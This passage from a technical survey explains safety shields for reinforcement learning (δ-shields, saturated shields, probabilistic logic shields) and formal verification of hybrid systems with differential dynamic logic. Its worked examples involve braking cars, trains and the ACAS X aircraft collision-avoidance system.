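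That was still too many to check at once. The researchers limited the horizon to ten steps, so each check covered only the roughly one million states reachable within that limit. They also chose a short horizon because, over an unlimited one, the probability of being caught is often 1 whatever the player does, and because errors in the model of the ghosts build up with every step. The largest maze took 269,426 checks and about six hours on a single processor core.

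These are the results over 300 training games per maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield made a large difference with one ghost but hardly changed the win rate with three or four. In the largest maze, the player scored much better but still never won. Jansen and colleagues blame the horizon, since ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround a player while each step looks acceptable. Their method of calculating risk may also have contributed. They calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the probabilities, but the best escape from one ghost can lead straight to another.

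In the other experiment, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse while avoiding other forklifts. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift delivered all its packages in 16% of runs without a shield, 31% with two crossings shielded and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight added little.

Cano Córdoba faced a similar problem when combining shields for a self-parking car in a driving simulator. The car has one shield per nearby pedestrian and may take only the actions that every shield allows. In principle, one shield could allow only acceleration and another only braking, which would leave the car with no allowed action. This never happened in the simulations, probably because hard braking is nearly always safe at parking speeds.

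### How acceptable steps add up

Suppose the car's designers want the risk of the whole journey to be at most 0.03 and use a shield with δ = 0.1. The car meets the obstacle and swerves, which the shield allows because swerving is the safest action. If the car ends up on the shoulder, the shield also allows it to rejoin traffic, since 0.1 × 0.50 is no more than 0.05. A car that does this has a total risk of 0.05, which exceeds the limit.

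Both comparisons were correct, but the shield doesn't require the car to take the safe follow-up that made swerving look good. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can lead to high overall risk.

Raising δ above 0.1 would solve the problem here, but no setting works for every model. Heck and colleagues prove that for any journey limit and any δ, both strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the shield allows an action that makes the limit impossible to keep, and another in which it blocks an action even though no policy could break the limit. Both failures can happen with our car. If the limit is 0.01, a shield with δ = 0.1 lets the car brake, even though braking alone has a risk of 0.02, which exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.06, nothing the car does can break it, but a shield with δ = 0.2 still stops the car from rejoining.

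Repeated choices make the problem much worse. Suppose a car with a failing sensor can pull over, at a risk of 0.02, or drive on for another minute. Driving on has a 1% chance of causing a crash, and if there is no crash, the car faces the same choice again. Assuming it pulls over next time, the risk of driving on is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298. That is about one and a half times the risk of pulling over, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it, and so does Cano Córdoba's version with λ = 0.98. But the shield allows it again a minute later for the same reason. If the car keeps driving on, the chance of a crash within a hundred minutes is 63%. Cano Córdoba uses a similar model to show that a crash can become arbitrarily close to certain, however close λ is to 1.

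Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter rule that assumes the worst possible choices after each action and applies a fixed limit to the resulting risk. With a limit of 0.03, the rule allows braking but blocks swerving, which has a worst-case risk of 0.05. The rule guarantees that the risk stays within the limit after any action it allows. But it would block both stopping and rejoining for a car already on the shoulder, leaving the car no allowed action. Jansen and colleagues also worried that a shield using this rule would be too restrictive for the software to learn much.

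### Why a perfect shield is impossible

An ideal shield would keep every policy within the journey limit and never interfere with a policy that already stays within it. Heck and colleagues call the first property safety and the second permissiveness. If the limit is zero, a shield can have both by blocking every action after which a bad state can no longer be ruled out. But they prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can have both.

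A car can illustrate the proof. Traffic sends it down street A or street B with equal probability. On either street it can wait behind a lorry, with no risk, or overtake, with a risk of 0.06. The risk limit for the whole journey is 0.03. A policy of overtaking only on street A has a risk of 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, which is within the limit, and the same is true of overtaking only on street B. A policy of overtaking on both streets has a risk of 0.06, which exceeds the limit.

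Now the car is on street A and is about to overtake. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the policy that overtakes on street A but waits on street B. A permissive shield must therefore allow overtaking on street A and, for the same reason, on street B. But then it also allows the policy that overtakes on both streets, so it isn't safe.

The difficulty is that the limit concerns everything that could have happened, while the shield sees only what did happen. Remembering the whole journey so far doesn't help, because the missing information is what the software would have done on the other street. (Heck and colleagues use a starker version, in which the reckless action always ends in a crash and the limit is 0.5.)

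### What a shield can assume about the other street

A shield can't see the other branches, so it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the software would have made the safest choices everywhere else. Its budget starts as the journey limit minus the lowest achievable risk. Each choice reduces the budget by its extra risk over the safest choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. If a choice would exceed the remaining budget, the shield replaces it with the safest action.

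For the car in the brake-or-swerve example, with a limit of 0.03, the budget is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. Braking would use 0.015, so the shield allows it. Rejoining from the shoulder would use 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.045, so the shield blocks it. This is the correct result, which the δ-shield failed to give. The method works here because the car has no choices in any other branch. In the two-street example, overtaking uses 0.03 on either street and the budget is 0.03, so the optimistic shield allows both, and together they exceed the limit.

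A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could have, and allows a risky choice only once the choices so far have brought that risk down to the limit. On each of streets A and B, it blocks overtaking because it assumes that the software would overtake on the other. The journey risk is then zero, even though the limit allows some risk.

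Heck and colleagues also define saturated shields. A saturated shield is safe, and it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. There are usually many of them:

| Shield | Overtaking on A | Overtaking on B | Highest journey risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 0.06 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |
| Saturated, favouring A | Allowed | Blocked | 0.03 |
| Saturated, favouring B | Blocked | Allowed | 0.03 |

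Other shields let the car overtake at random on both streets, with probabilities that add up to 1. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but the proof doesn't determine which one to use. Somebody has to decide where the car may take risks, and that depends on where overtaking is most useful.

### Building a shield from experience

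The existence proof doesn't give a general method for computing a saturated shield, so Heck and colleagues work toward one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and the choices the software made in them. They add each choice to the shield and calculate the highest risk of any policy the enlarged shield would allow, keeping the choice only if that risk is within the journey limit. Every shield they keep is safe, and the process converges to a saturated one.

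The order of the log entries matters. If overtaking on street A comes first, it uses up all the permitted risk, and the shield will never allow overtaking on street B, even if that would be more useful.

An online version needs no log. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, records what the software tries to do during each run, and extends the shield before the next one. The shield therefore always blocks the first attempt at a risky action, even if it allows that action in later runs. Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee. A car on street A would get permission to overtake there, but it would also have got permission on street B if traffic had sent it there instead.

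The shields were tested on four models: a corridor with slippery floors, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The largest model had about 87,000 states. The table gives results for software that pursued its goal without regard for safety, under a journey limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the risk of a bad state, followed by the share of the software's choices that the shield allowed.

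| Model | Risk without shield | Only the safest actions | Additive δ-shield | Online | From a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Small drone task | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone task | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

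In the corridor, a shield that permitted only the safest actions blocked 98% of the software's choices, even though the software was already within the limit. The additive δ-shield, which uses a fixed margin, did nothing in two of the models and let the software break the limit. In the large drone task, it happened to work very well and allowed more choices than the shields with a guarantee. This seems typical of δ-shields. Some settings work for some models, and the only way to find out which is to check the result.

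The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. The pessimistic one allowed almost exactly the same choices as the shield that permits only the safest actions. The optimistic one left the unsafe software with a risk of 0.586 in the large drone task, nearly three times the limit.

Speed was not an obstacle, as the online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second on one processor core at the standard run length of 50 steps. None of the shields added more than 500 megabytes of memory. Longer runs slow the shield down because it has to recognise each history separately. In the small drone task, the rate fell from 2,200 decisions a second for ten-step runs to 300 for 200-step runs. Heck and colleagues also built shields that look only at the current state. These learn faster from a log and sometimes allow more actions, but in several models they allowed far fewer, because an action may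 be acceptable after one history and not after another.

All the guarantees assume that the MDP is correct and fully known. Shields built from learned models also need an argument that the model is accurate.

### Making the software declare its plans

The impossibility proof applies to shields that have access only to the history and the current choice. If the software must also declare in advance how much risk it will take in each branch, the shield can enforce those limits. In the two-street example, the software might declare a risk of 0.06 for street A and zero for street B. The average is 0.03, so the shield accepts the plan, and if the car ends up on street B, the shield makes it wait.

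Several recent shields take a similar approach. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the software chooses how much risk it may still take in each possible next state. *ProSh* (2025) pairs every state with a remaining budget. It requires that the average budget after a step approximately match the budget before the step, and that some policy can stay approximately within the budget.

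For the car with a journey limit of 0.03, this is more flexible than blocking it from rejoining. If the car swerves, it reaches the shoulder one time in ten, so it can have a risk budget of 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.30 there. If it then rejoins with probability q, its risk on the shoulder is 0.05 + 0.45q, which stays within the budget as long as q is at most 5/9.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a budget of this kind can also be permissive. Under certain conditions on the model, the shield allows every policy that respects the limit if its risk bounds are exact, and comes close to doing so if they are slightly off. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues, because the software gives the shield the information that was missing in their proof.

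A cruder approach divides the limit among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step an allowance and proves that the whole run stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit. It also requires a backup policy that meets the limit from every starting state. The allowances can cover an endless journey if they shrink fast enough. With a limit of 0.03, for example, the first step could have 0.015 and each later step half as much as the one before. But a car on this schedule soon has almost no allowance left, even if it has taken no risks.

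### Shields that change the odds

Some shields don't block actions at all. They make dangerous actions less likely. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, start from software that chooses actions at random with certain probabilities. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

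new probability of a = (old probability of a) × P(safe after a) / P(safe under the old policy).

Suppose that under the old policy, the car on the shoulder is equally likely to stop or rejoin. Stopping is safe with probability 0.95 and rejoining with probability 0.50, so the old policy is safe with probability 0.725. The new policy rejoins with probability 0.5 × 0.50 / 0.725 = 0.345, which lowers the risk of a crash from 0.275 to 0.205.

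Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state. If p is the probability that a randomly chosen action is safe, the old policy's probability of acting safely is the average of p, and the new policy's is the average of p² divided by the average of p. The second figure can't be lower, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. This is a claim about the relative safety of two policies, and it requires no limit on risk.

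The guarantee is weak, though. The shield multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their safety probabilities, so it has the same problem with small risks as Cano Córdoba's measure. If the car would brake or swerve with equal probability, the shield lowers the probability of braking only from 0.5 to 0.496. And if the car always rejoins traffic from the shoulder, the shield changes nothing, because the policy contains no other action to favour.

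The method is attractive because it doesn't require a full MDP and can use uncertain sensor readings directly. The engineer writes a few rules, such as "accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time", and sensors supply the probability that an obstacle is there. If that probability is 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Yang and colleagues tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing game. With noisy sensors, software with this shield broke the safety rules 51% less often during training than unshielded software, and 25% less often than software with a shield that simply rejected unsafe actions. In the racing game, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the rules ignored the car's momentum.

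Momentum matters only if the shield looks more than one step ahead, and doing that with rules is slow. In a version of PAC-MAN, one evaluation took 0.01 seconds for a single step, 0.66 seconds for three steps and 27 seconds for four. But looking further ahead reduced violations, relative to the same baseline, from 0.82 with one step to 0.57 with three.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this drawback by judging longer manoeuvres as a whole. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Its safety is the probability that every step in it is safe, averaged over the ways it could unfold. The software learns this probability from experience. After each step, it multiplies that step's safety by its current estimate for the rest of the option, then moves its earlier estimate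 towards the product. The shield then reweights options exactly as Yang and colleagues reweight single actions.

Ascari and colleagues tried this in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it had to turn away early. Compared with the one-step shield, learning the estimates during training cut violations by 75%, and learning them beforehand cut violations by 98%. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison, because learning beforehand needs extra data. The researchers assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors, and they supplied the options by hand.

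They also prove that the correct safety figures exist and are unique, provided every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The proof doesn't show how close a trained neural network comes to those figures, so the comparison between two options rests on an estimate. The earlier problem also recurs at a larger scale, because a journey consists of many options and nothing limits their combined risk.

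## How can one manoeuvre be proved safer than another when motion is continuous?

The algorithms described so far need a model with a finite number of states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a model of its motion has infinitely many. Engineers can divide the road into cells and the speeds into bands, but the proof then applies only to that discrete model. Theorem proving can handle continuous motion directly.

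A car is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete control decisions, such as a computer's command to brake. *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* (Platzer, 2025) surveys differential dynamic logic, which is used to prove facts about such systems. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, to verify ground robots, train controllers and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

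### Programs that include motion

The logic describes a system as a hybrid program, which can contain these parts:

- x := e sets x to the value e.
- ?P continues if P is true and abandons the run otherwise.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β, and the model leaves open which.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α* repeats α any number of times, including zero.
- x′ = v, v′ = a & Q lets the position x change at rate v and the speed v change at rate a, for any length of time during which Q stays true.

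The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of α. A safety claim usually has the form "start → [α]P", which means that if the system starts in a suitable state, P holds whatever choices it makes and however long it runs.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point e. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A:

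((a := −B ∪ (?G; a := A)); move)*

The test G allows acceleration only if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e. The left-hand side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for the full T seconds and then braked.

A car can have the same controls. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, can brake at 5 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², and makes a decision every half second. It needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes now, and 54.35 metres if it accelerates for half a second first. If the wall is 45 metres away, braking avoids a crash and accelerating can make one unavoidable. Braking is therefore safer in the strictest sense, provided the car keeps braking afterwards. The horizon is unlimited, because the star covers any number of decisions.

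If the wall is only 30 metres away, the car hits it with either action. Determining which action gives the lower impact speed then requires a formula that compares two motions.

### Differential invariants

One way to prove a formula about motion is to solve the equations of motion. For a vehicle at position x with speed v and constant braking B, the position after time t is x + vt − Bt²/2, and KeYmaera X can pass the resulting inequality to an algorithm that decides such arithmetic. But Platzer notes that most differential equations have no solution that anyone can write as a formula.

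A differential invariant avoids the solution altogether. For the braking car, consider the quantity v² + 2Bx. Its rate of change is

2v·v′ + 2B·x′ = 2v·(−B) + 2B·v = 0,

so it keeps its starting value for as long as the car brakes. If v² + 2Bx is at most 2Be at the start, it is still at most 2Be later. Since v² is never negative, x can't exceed e, and the car never passes the point.

The same idea works for inequalities. If a quantity is at least zero at the start, and its rate of change is at least zero wherever the motion can go, then it never becomes negative. The prover finds this rate, called the Lie derivative, by differentiating the quantity and substituting the equations of motion for x′ and v′.

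Platzer reports that for polynomial equations of motion, the logic can prove every true invariant and disprove every false one. Someone still has to propose an invariant that implies the safety claim.

### Two cars and a wall

*Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) extends differential dynamic logic to prove claims like "braking earlier gives a lower collision speed". In its main example, two cars start from rest one unit from a wall. Car 1 accelerates at 1 and car 2 at 2, so car 1 hits the wall at a speed of √2 (about 1.41) and car 2 at 2.

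Car 2 has the higher acceleration at every moment, and therefore the higher speed at every moment. This doesn't prove that it hits the wall faster, because the cars reach the wall at different times. Car 2 reaches it at time 1, when car 1 is only halfway there and has a speed of 1. Car 1 then accelerates for another 0.41 units of time before it hits the wall.

The conclusion happens to be true here, but the same argument can lead to a false one. Suppose both cars are set to switch to an acceleration of 10 at time 1. Car 2 has hit the wall by then, at a speed of 2. Car 1 covers the second half of the distance at the new acceleration and hits the wall at a speed of √11, about 3.3, even though its acceleration was never set higher than car 2's.

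Kolčák and colleagues compare the cars at equal positions instead:

| Position | Car 1: time | Car 1: speed | Car 2: time | Car 2: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Car 2 is faster in every row, and the last row is the comparison we want. But the times differ within each row, and a differential invariant describes a single motion with a single clock.

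### Synchronizing two motions

The solution is to change the speed of one car's clock so that both cars pass each point together. Kolčák and colleagues call this time stretching. A time stretch function K converts a time on one clock into a time on the other. K must start at zero and increase smoothly, with its derivative K′ always above zero. In the example, car 2 reaches position s² at time s and car 1 reaches it at time √2·s, so K(s) = √2·s. To fit car 1's motion to car 2's clock, we multiply every rate of change in car 1's equations by K′.

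K often contains a logarithm or an exponential, which the logic can't express, so the proof rule avoids K. The engineer instead supplies a synchronizer, a pair of quantities g₁ and g₂, one for each motion, that are equal at the start and always increasing. For them to stay equal, K′ must be the ratio of their rates of change, which the prover can calculate without knowing K.

When the synchronizer is the pair of positions, the ratio is v₂/v₁. The synchronized motion of two cars with accelerations a₁ and a₂ is then

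x₂′ = v₂, v₂′ = a₂, x₁′ = v₁·(v₂/v₁) = v₂, v₁′ = a₁·(v₂/v₁),

for as long as both speeds are above zero. The two positions now change at the same rate, so the cars stay level.

The synchronization rule proves claims of the form

start → [motion 1; motion 2] (E → P).

Here E is an exit condition, such as "both cars are at the wall", and P is the comparison. The program runs one motion after the other, but they share no variables, so the possible end states are the same as if they ran side by side. The rule has five premises:

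1. At the start, g₁ = g₂.
2. Whenever E holds, g₁ = g₂.
3. g₁ is strictly increasing throughout motion 1.
4. g₂ is strictly increasing throughout motion 2.
5. After every run of the synchronized motion, E implies P.

The first four are usually easy to prove. The fifth is harder, but it concerns a single motion, so differential invariants apply to it. Kolčák and colleagues prove that the synchronized motion can reach exactly those pairs of end states in which g₁ = g₂, so the rule covers every case in the claim.

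The cars in the main example start at rest, which violates premises 3 and 4 because their positions are not yet increasing. Kolčák and colleagues prove this case by solving both equations, and use the new rule for cars that are already moving.

### The proof for constant acceleration

Let the cars start at the same position with speeds u₁ and u₂, where 0 < u₁ ≤ u₂, and let their accelerations satisfy 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ a₂. The claim is that their speeds after travelling any given distance satisfy v₁ ≤ v₂.

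The obvious candidate for an invariant is v₂ − v₁ ≥ 0. The difference v₂ − v₁ changes at a rate of a₂ − a₁·(v₂/v₁), which can be negative. For example, accelerations of 1 and 2 and speeds of 10 and 30 give 2 − 3 = −1. Because the gap in speed can shrink, the simple rule for inequalities doesn't apply, even though the gap never closes.

Kolčák and colleagues found another invariant with a computer search over polynomials of a fixed form:

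a₂(v₁² − u₁²) − a₁(v₂² − u₂²) = 0.

They write that they have no intuitive explanation for the invariant, but it follows from the school formula v² − u² = 2ax, which links speed to distance under constant acceleration. At the same distance x, the formula gives v₁² − u₁² = 2a₁x and v₂² − u₂² = 2a₂x. Multiplying the first by a₂ and the second by a₁ makes both right-hand sides 2a₁a₂x, so subtracting one equation from the other removes x and leaves the invariant.

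The prover checks it by differentiation. In the synchronized motion, the first term changes at the rate a₂·2v₁·a₁·(v₂/v₁) = 2a₁a₂v₂, and the second changes at the same rate, a₁·2v₂·a₂. Their difference starts at zero, so it stays zero.

If a₂ is zero, neither car accelerates and the claim is immediate. Otherwise, dividing the invariant by a₂ shows that v₁² has grown by a₁/a₂ times as much as v₂². Since a₁/a₂ is at most 1 and car 1 started no faster, v₁ can't exceed v₂.

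A shorter proof uses the fact that, in the synchronized motion, v₂² − v₁² changes at the rate 2v₂(a₂ − a₁). This rate is never negative, so v₂² − v₁² ≥ 0 is itself an invariant. Physically, kinetic energy grows with force times distance, and both cars have covered the same distance. This proof doesn't require the accelerations to be positive or constant, so it also works for braking.

### Braking earlier

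The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s, is 30 metres from the wall and can brake at 5 m/s². If it brakes at once, it hits the wall at 10 m/s. If it first travels another 10 metres at constant speed, it hits the wall at 14.1 m/s.

We can prove that braking earlier is never worse by comparing car 1, which brakes early, with car 2, which brakes late, at each position. Car 1's acceleration is never higher than car 2's at the same position, so v₂² − v₁² can't decrease as the cars move forward. It grows from 0 to 100 while only car 1 brakes and stays at 100 once both do. The proof doesn't depend on these numbers, so it holds for every starting speed, distance and braking rate.

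A constant braking rate would eventually make the speed negative, so each motion must end when the car stops. The claim compares the cars only if both reach the wall. If the early braker stops short, the formula is trivially true, which is harmless because that car has avoided the crash.

### Friction and engine modes

The other two case studies by Kolčák and colleagues involve motions that are harder to compare. In one, two objects slow down in different fluids. Linear drag slows the first at a rate equal to its speed v, and turbulent drag slows the second at a rate of v². The exact solutions contain exponentials and logarithms, so KeYmaera X can't use them.

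The claim is that at the same position, the object with turbulent drag is at least as fast as the other, provided it starts at least as fast and neither starts above speed 1. Let w be the speed of the object with turbulent drag. After synchronization, w minus the other object's speed changes at the rate w − w², which is never negative while w is at most 1. Since drag only slows the object, w stays at or below 1, so the difference never falls below its starting value, which is at least zero.

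Without the limit on speed, the order can reverse. If both objects start at speed 3, then after one unit of distance the one with linear drag is moving at speed 2 and the one with turbulent drag at only 1.1.

In the remaining case study, a car's engine provides high acceleration up to a certain speed and lower acceleration beyond it. A simplified model uses the high acceleration throughout. Kolčák and colleagues synchronize the simplified car with each engine mode in turn to show that the simplified car is at least as fast at every position. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but the text describes it correctly.) An engineer can therefore use the simplified model to bound the real car's collision speed.

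### Checking only the worst case

While working with an industrial partner, Kolčák and colleagues often encountered claims that a system is less safe when a parameter is larger. This property, called monotonicity, is useful when a complete safety proof is too difficult, because engineers who have proved monotonicity need to test only the largest value.

Suppose the brakes of the car 30 metres from the wall may engage anywhere within the first 10 metres. The proof above shows that braking later never lowers the impact speed, so one test at 10 metres gives the highest impact speed for the whole range, 14.1 m/s. This approach avoids more tests as the number of parameters grows. Testing every combination of three parameters at ten values each takes 1,000 tests, but if the system is monotone in all three, one test with each parameter at its worst value is enough.

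Intuition is an unreliable guide to whether a system is monotone. Higher speed reverses the order of the two drag laws, and in Wongpiromsarn's example of pedestrians on the pavement, slowing gently made a collision more likely. A controller can also make a monotone system non-monotone. If cars brake automatically within 50 metres of an obstacle, a car 49 metres away may soon be going slower than one 51 metres away.

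When monotonicity holds, it can make much larger systems tractable. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which a larger state and a larger input always lead to a larger next state. It also assumes that every state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe. A car approaching a wall fits both assumptions if its acceleration is an outside input, because starting further forward or going faster never leaves it further back.

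Alavi and colleagues train a neural network to produce a barrier certificate, a function that is low on the starting states, high on the unsafe ones, and can't rise past a threshold between the two as the system moves. They assume, but don't prove, that the system is monotone, meaning that its motion preserves an ordering of the states. This ordering lets a program verify the function with a finite number of checks at the boundaries of cells instead of sampling the whole space densely. They certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

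*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to probabilistic models. The method orders states by their probability of staying safe and uses that order to discard choices the model checker would otherwise explore, which made model checking about ten times faster. The results are guaranteed to err on the side of caution only if the assumed order is correct.

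Feng and colleagues require monotonicity, meaning that the safe region may only grow as the system gains information. In one version of their train example, the brakes respond imperfectly to commands, and the controller has only bounds on their effect, which measurements gradually tighten. For a train at 30 m/s, a guaranteed braking rate of 0.7 m/s² means a stopping distance of 643 metres. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.9 m/s², the distance falls to 500 metres, and every position that was safe before remains safe.

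### Limits of the synchronization rule

The rule has no probabilities. Hybrid programs can include uncertainty, but only as a range of possible values. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) defends this approach by arguing that a disturbance with a 5% probability may still happen at some point in a long drive. In a model like theirs, a disturbance of up to 1 m/s² against the brakes would increase our car's worst-case stopping distance from 40 to 50 metres. Using ranges works well for proving that a car always stops in time, but it can't show that one action has a 2% risk and another 3%.

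The synchronization rule also compares only two motions at a time, so it doesn't directly cover a road with many interacting vehicles. Platzer lists separate extensions of the logic for chance and for systems with many vehicles, but the rule isn't part of either.

Choosing the invariant still takes human effort or a search. Choosing the synchronizer is easier, and Kolčák and colleagues used position in every case study, since the cars always met at a fixed point. Position would be harder to justify for a moving obstacle, because a car that brakes earlier arrives later, and by then a pedestrian may have stepped into or out of its path.

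### Refinement

Another way to relate two hybrid programs is to compare the states they can reach. *Differential Refinement Logic* (Loos and Platzer, 2016) adds a formula α ≤ β, which means that β can reach every state α can reach from the current state. If β never reaches a bad state, then neither does α, so a safety proof for β carries over to α.

Refinement therefore supports the weak claim that α is at least as safe as β, because α can't cause any crash that β can't. But refinement can't rank the two cars at the wall, which arrive at speeds of √2 and 2, because neither can reach the other's final state. Kolčák and colleagues describe the two extensions as independent and suggest combining them.

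The main use of refinement is to move from a simple model to a realistic one. In a simple model, our car can accelerate until it is 40 metres from the wall, because the controller reacts the instant the car gets there. A real controller reacts only every half second, so the car must stop accelerating at 54.35 metres. The simple model is easier to prove safe, and if the realistic controller refines it, the realistic controller is safe too.

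*Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) implements the logic in KeYmaera X with about 300 lines of code in the prover's core. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) partly automates the transfer of proofs between models. For the braking car, the engineer has to prove two facts about the change: that the new test for accelerating is at least as strict as the old one, and that the car can't cross the old limit before the controller's next decision. The prover extends these facts to the whole system. In an aircraft model, the method reduced a proof from more than 200 commands to 16.

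The transfer works only if the new system does nothing that the old one couldn't. If engineers give the car a new option, such as swerving, they need a new proof for it.

### Comparing a system with a faulty copy of itself

Bohrer and Platzer compared separate runs in this family of logics before Kolčák and colleagues did. *A Hybrid, Dynamic Logic for Hybrid-Dynamic Information Flow* (2018) introduced a version that can name individual states, which makes it easier to state properties of several runs. Bohrer and Platzer used it to find and fix a bug in a model of a smart electricity grid.

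Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare a system with a copy in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. They call a system robustly safe if the attacked copy is safe whenever the original is. As with other claims of relative safety, this can be proved without proving that the original is safe, and they report a case study in which current methods could not prove the original safe.

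In their example of a car approaching an obstacle, a car with one speed sensor is not robustly safe, because a false reading can make it accelerate too late. A car that takes a majority vote of three speed sensors is robustly safe against an attack on any one of them. They also analysed models of an anti-lock braking system and of MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

One of their proof methods, self-composition, puts two copies of the system into a single program, with different variable names, so that KeYmaera X can treat the comparison as an ordinary safety property. Both copies must make the same choices, except those the attacker controls, and each stretch of motion must last equally long in both. The timing requirement is reasonable for a sensor attack, which doesn't change how often the controller runs, but it would not work for the two cars at the wall, which have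 to be compared at different times.

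## Has a real system been checked for missed safer actions?

Yes, researchers have checked ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's large airliners. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot how to change height if one comes too close. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table of scores from which ACAS X picks its advice. At almost 650 billion points, they looked for cases where they could prove another choice safe but not the table's. The FAA sponsored the work, and the researchers passed their findings to the ACAS X design team.

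They had to compare advisories because aircraft, like cars, can get into situations where no action prevents a collision.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The bad state is a near mid-air collision, which means another aircraft (the intruder) comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft carrying ACAS X (the ownship).

ACAS X can issue 16 advisories, all about vertical speed. Eight limit it, for example "do not climb" or "do not descend faster than 1,000 ft/min". Two are instructions to maintain the current climb or descent, and two are instructions to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The other four strengthen an earlier advisory, to 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min. ACAS X can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

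The scores come from an MDP that gives the probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. A near mid-air collision has a large negative score, and an advisory has a small negative score because needless alerts distract pilots. For each advisory in each situation, a program computes the expected total score of everything that could follow and stores it in the table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest stored situations, sometimes adjusts the scores (for example, when the ground is close), and picks the advisory with the best score.

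ACAS X therefore already compares actions, mostly by how likely each is to lead to a collision. But its choices are only as good as the MDP, so Jeannin and colleagues built a separate model to check those choices.

### A safe region for each advisory

The separate model has no probabilities. For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory can't have a near mid-air collision. They made these assumptions:

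- Seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The intruder's vertical speed is constant too.
- ACAS X knows every position and speed exactly.
- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, and then changes vertical speed at a rate of at least g/4, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity (g/3 if the advisory strengthens an earlier one).

Because the paths are straight, the intruder moves along a single horizontal line relative to the ownship. If that line never comes within 500 feet of the ownship, there is no danger. Otherwise the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally for one known period, and only their heights during that period matter.

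Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. The pilot may climb faster, so the check uses the lowest path that still complies. The advisory is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this path for the whole period.

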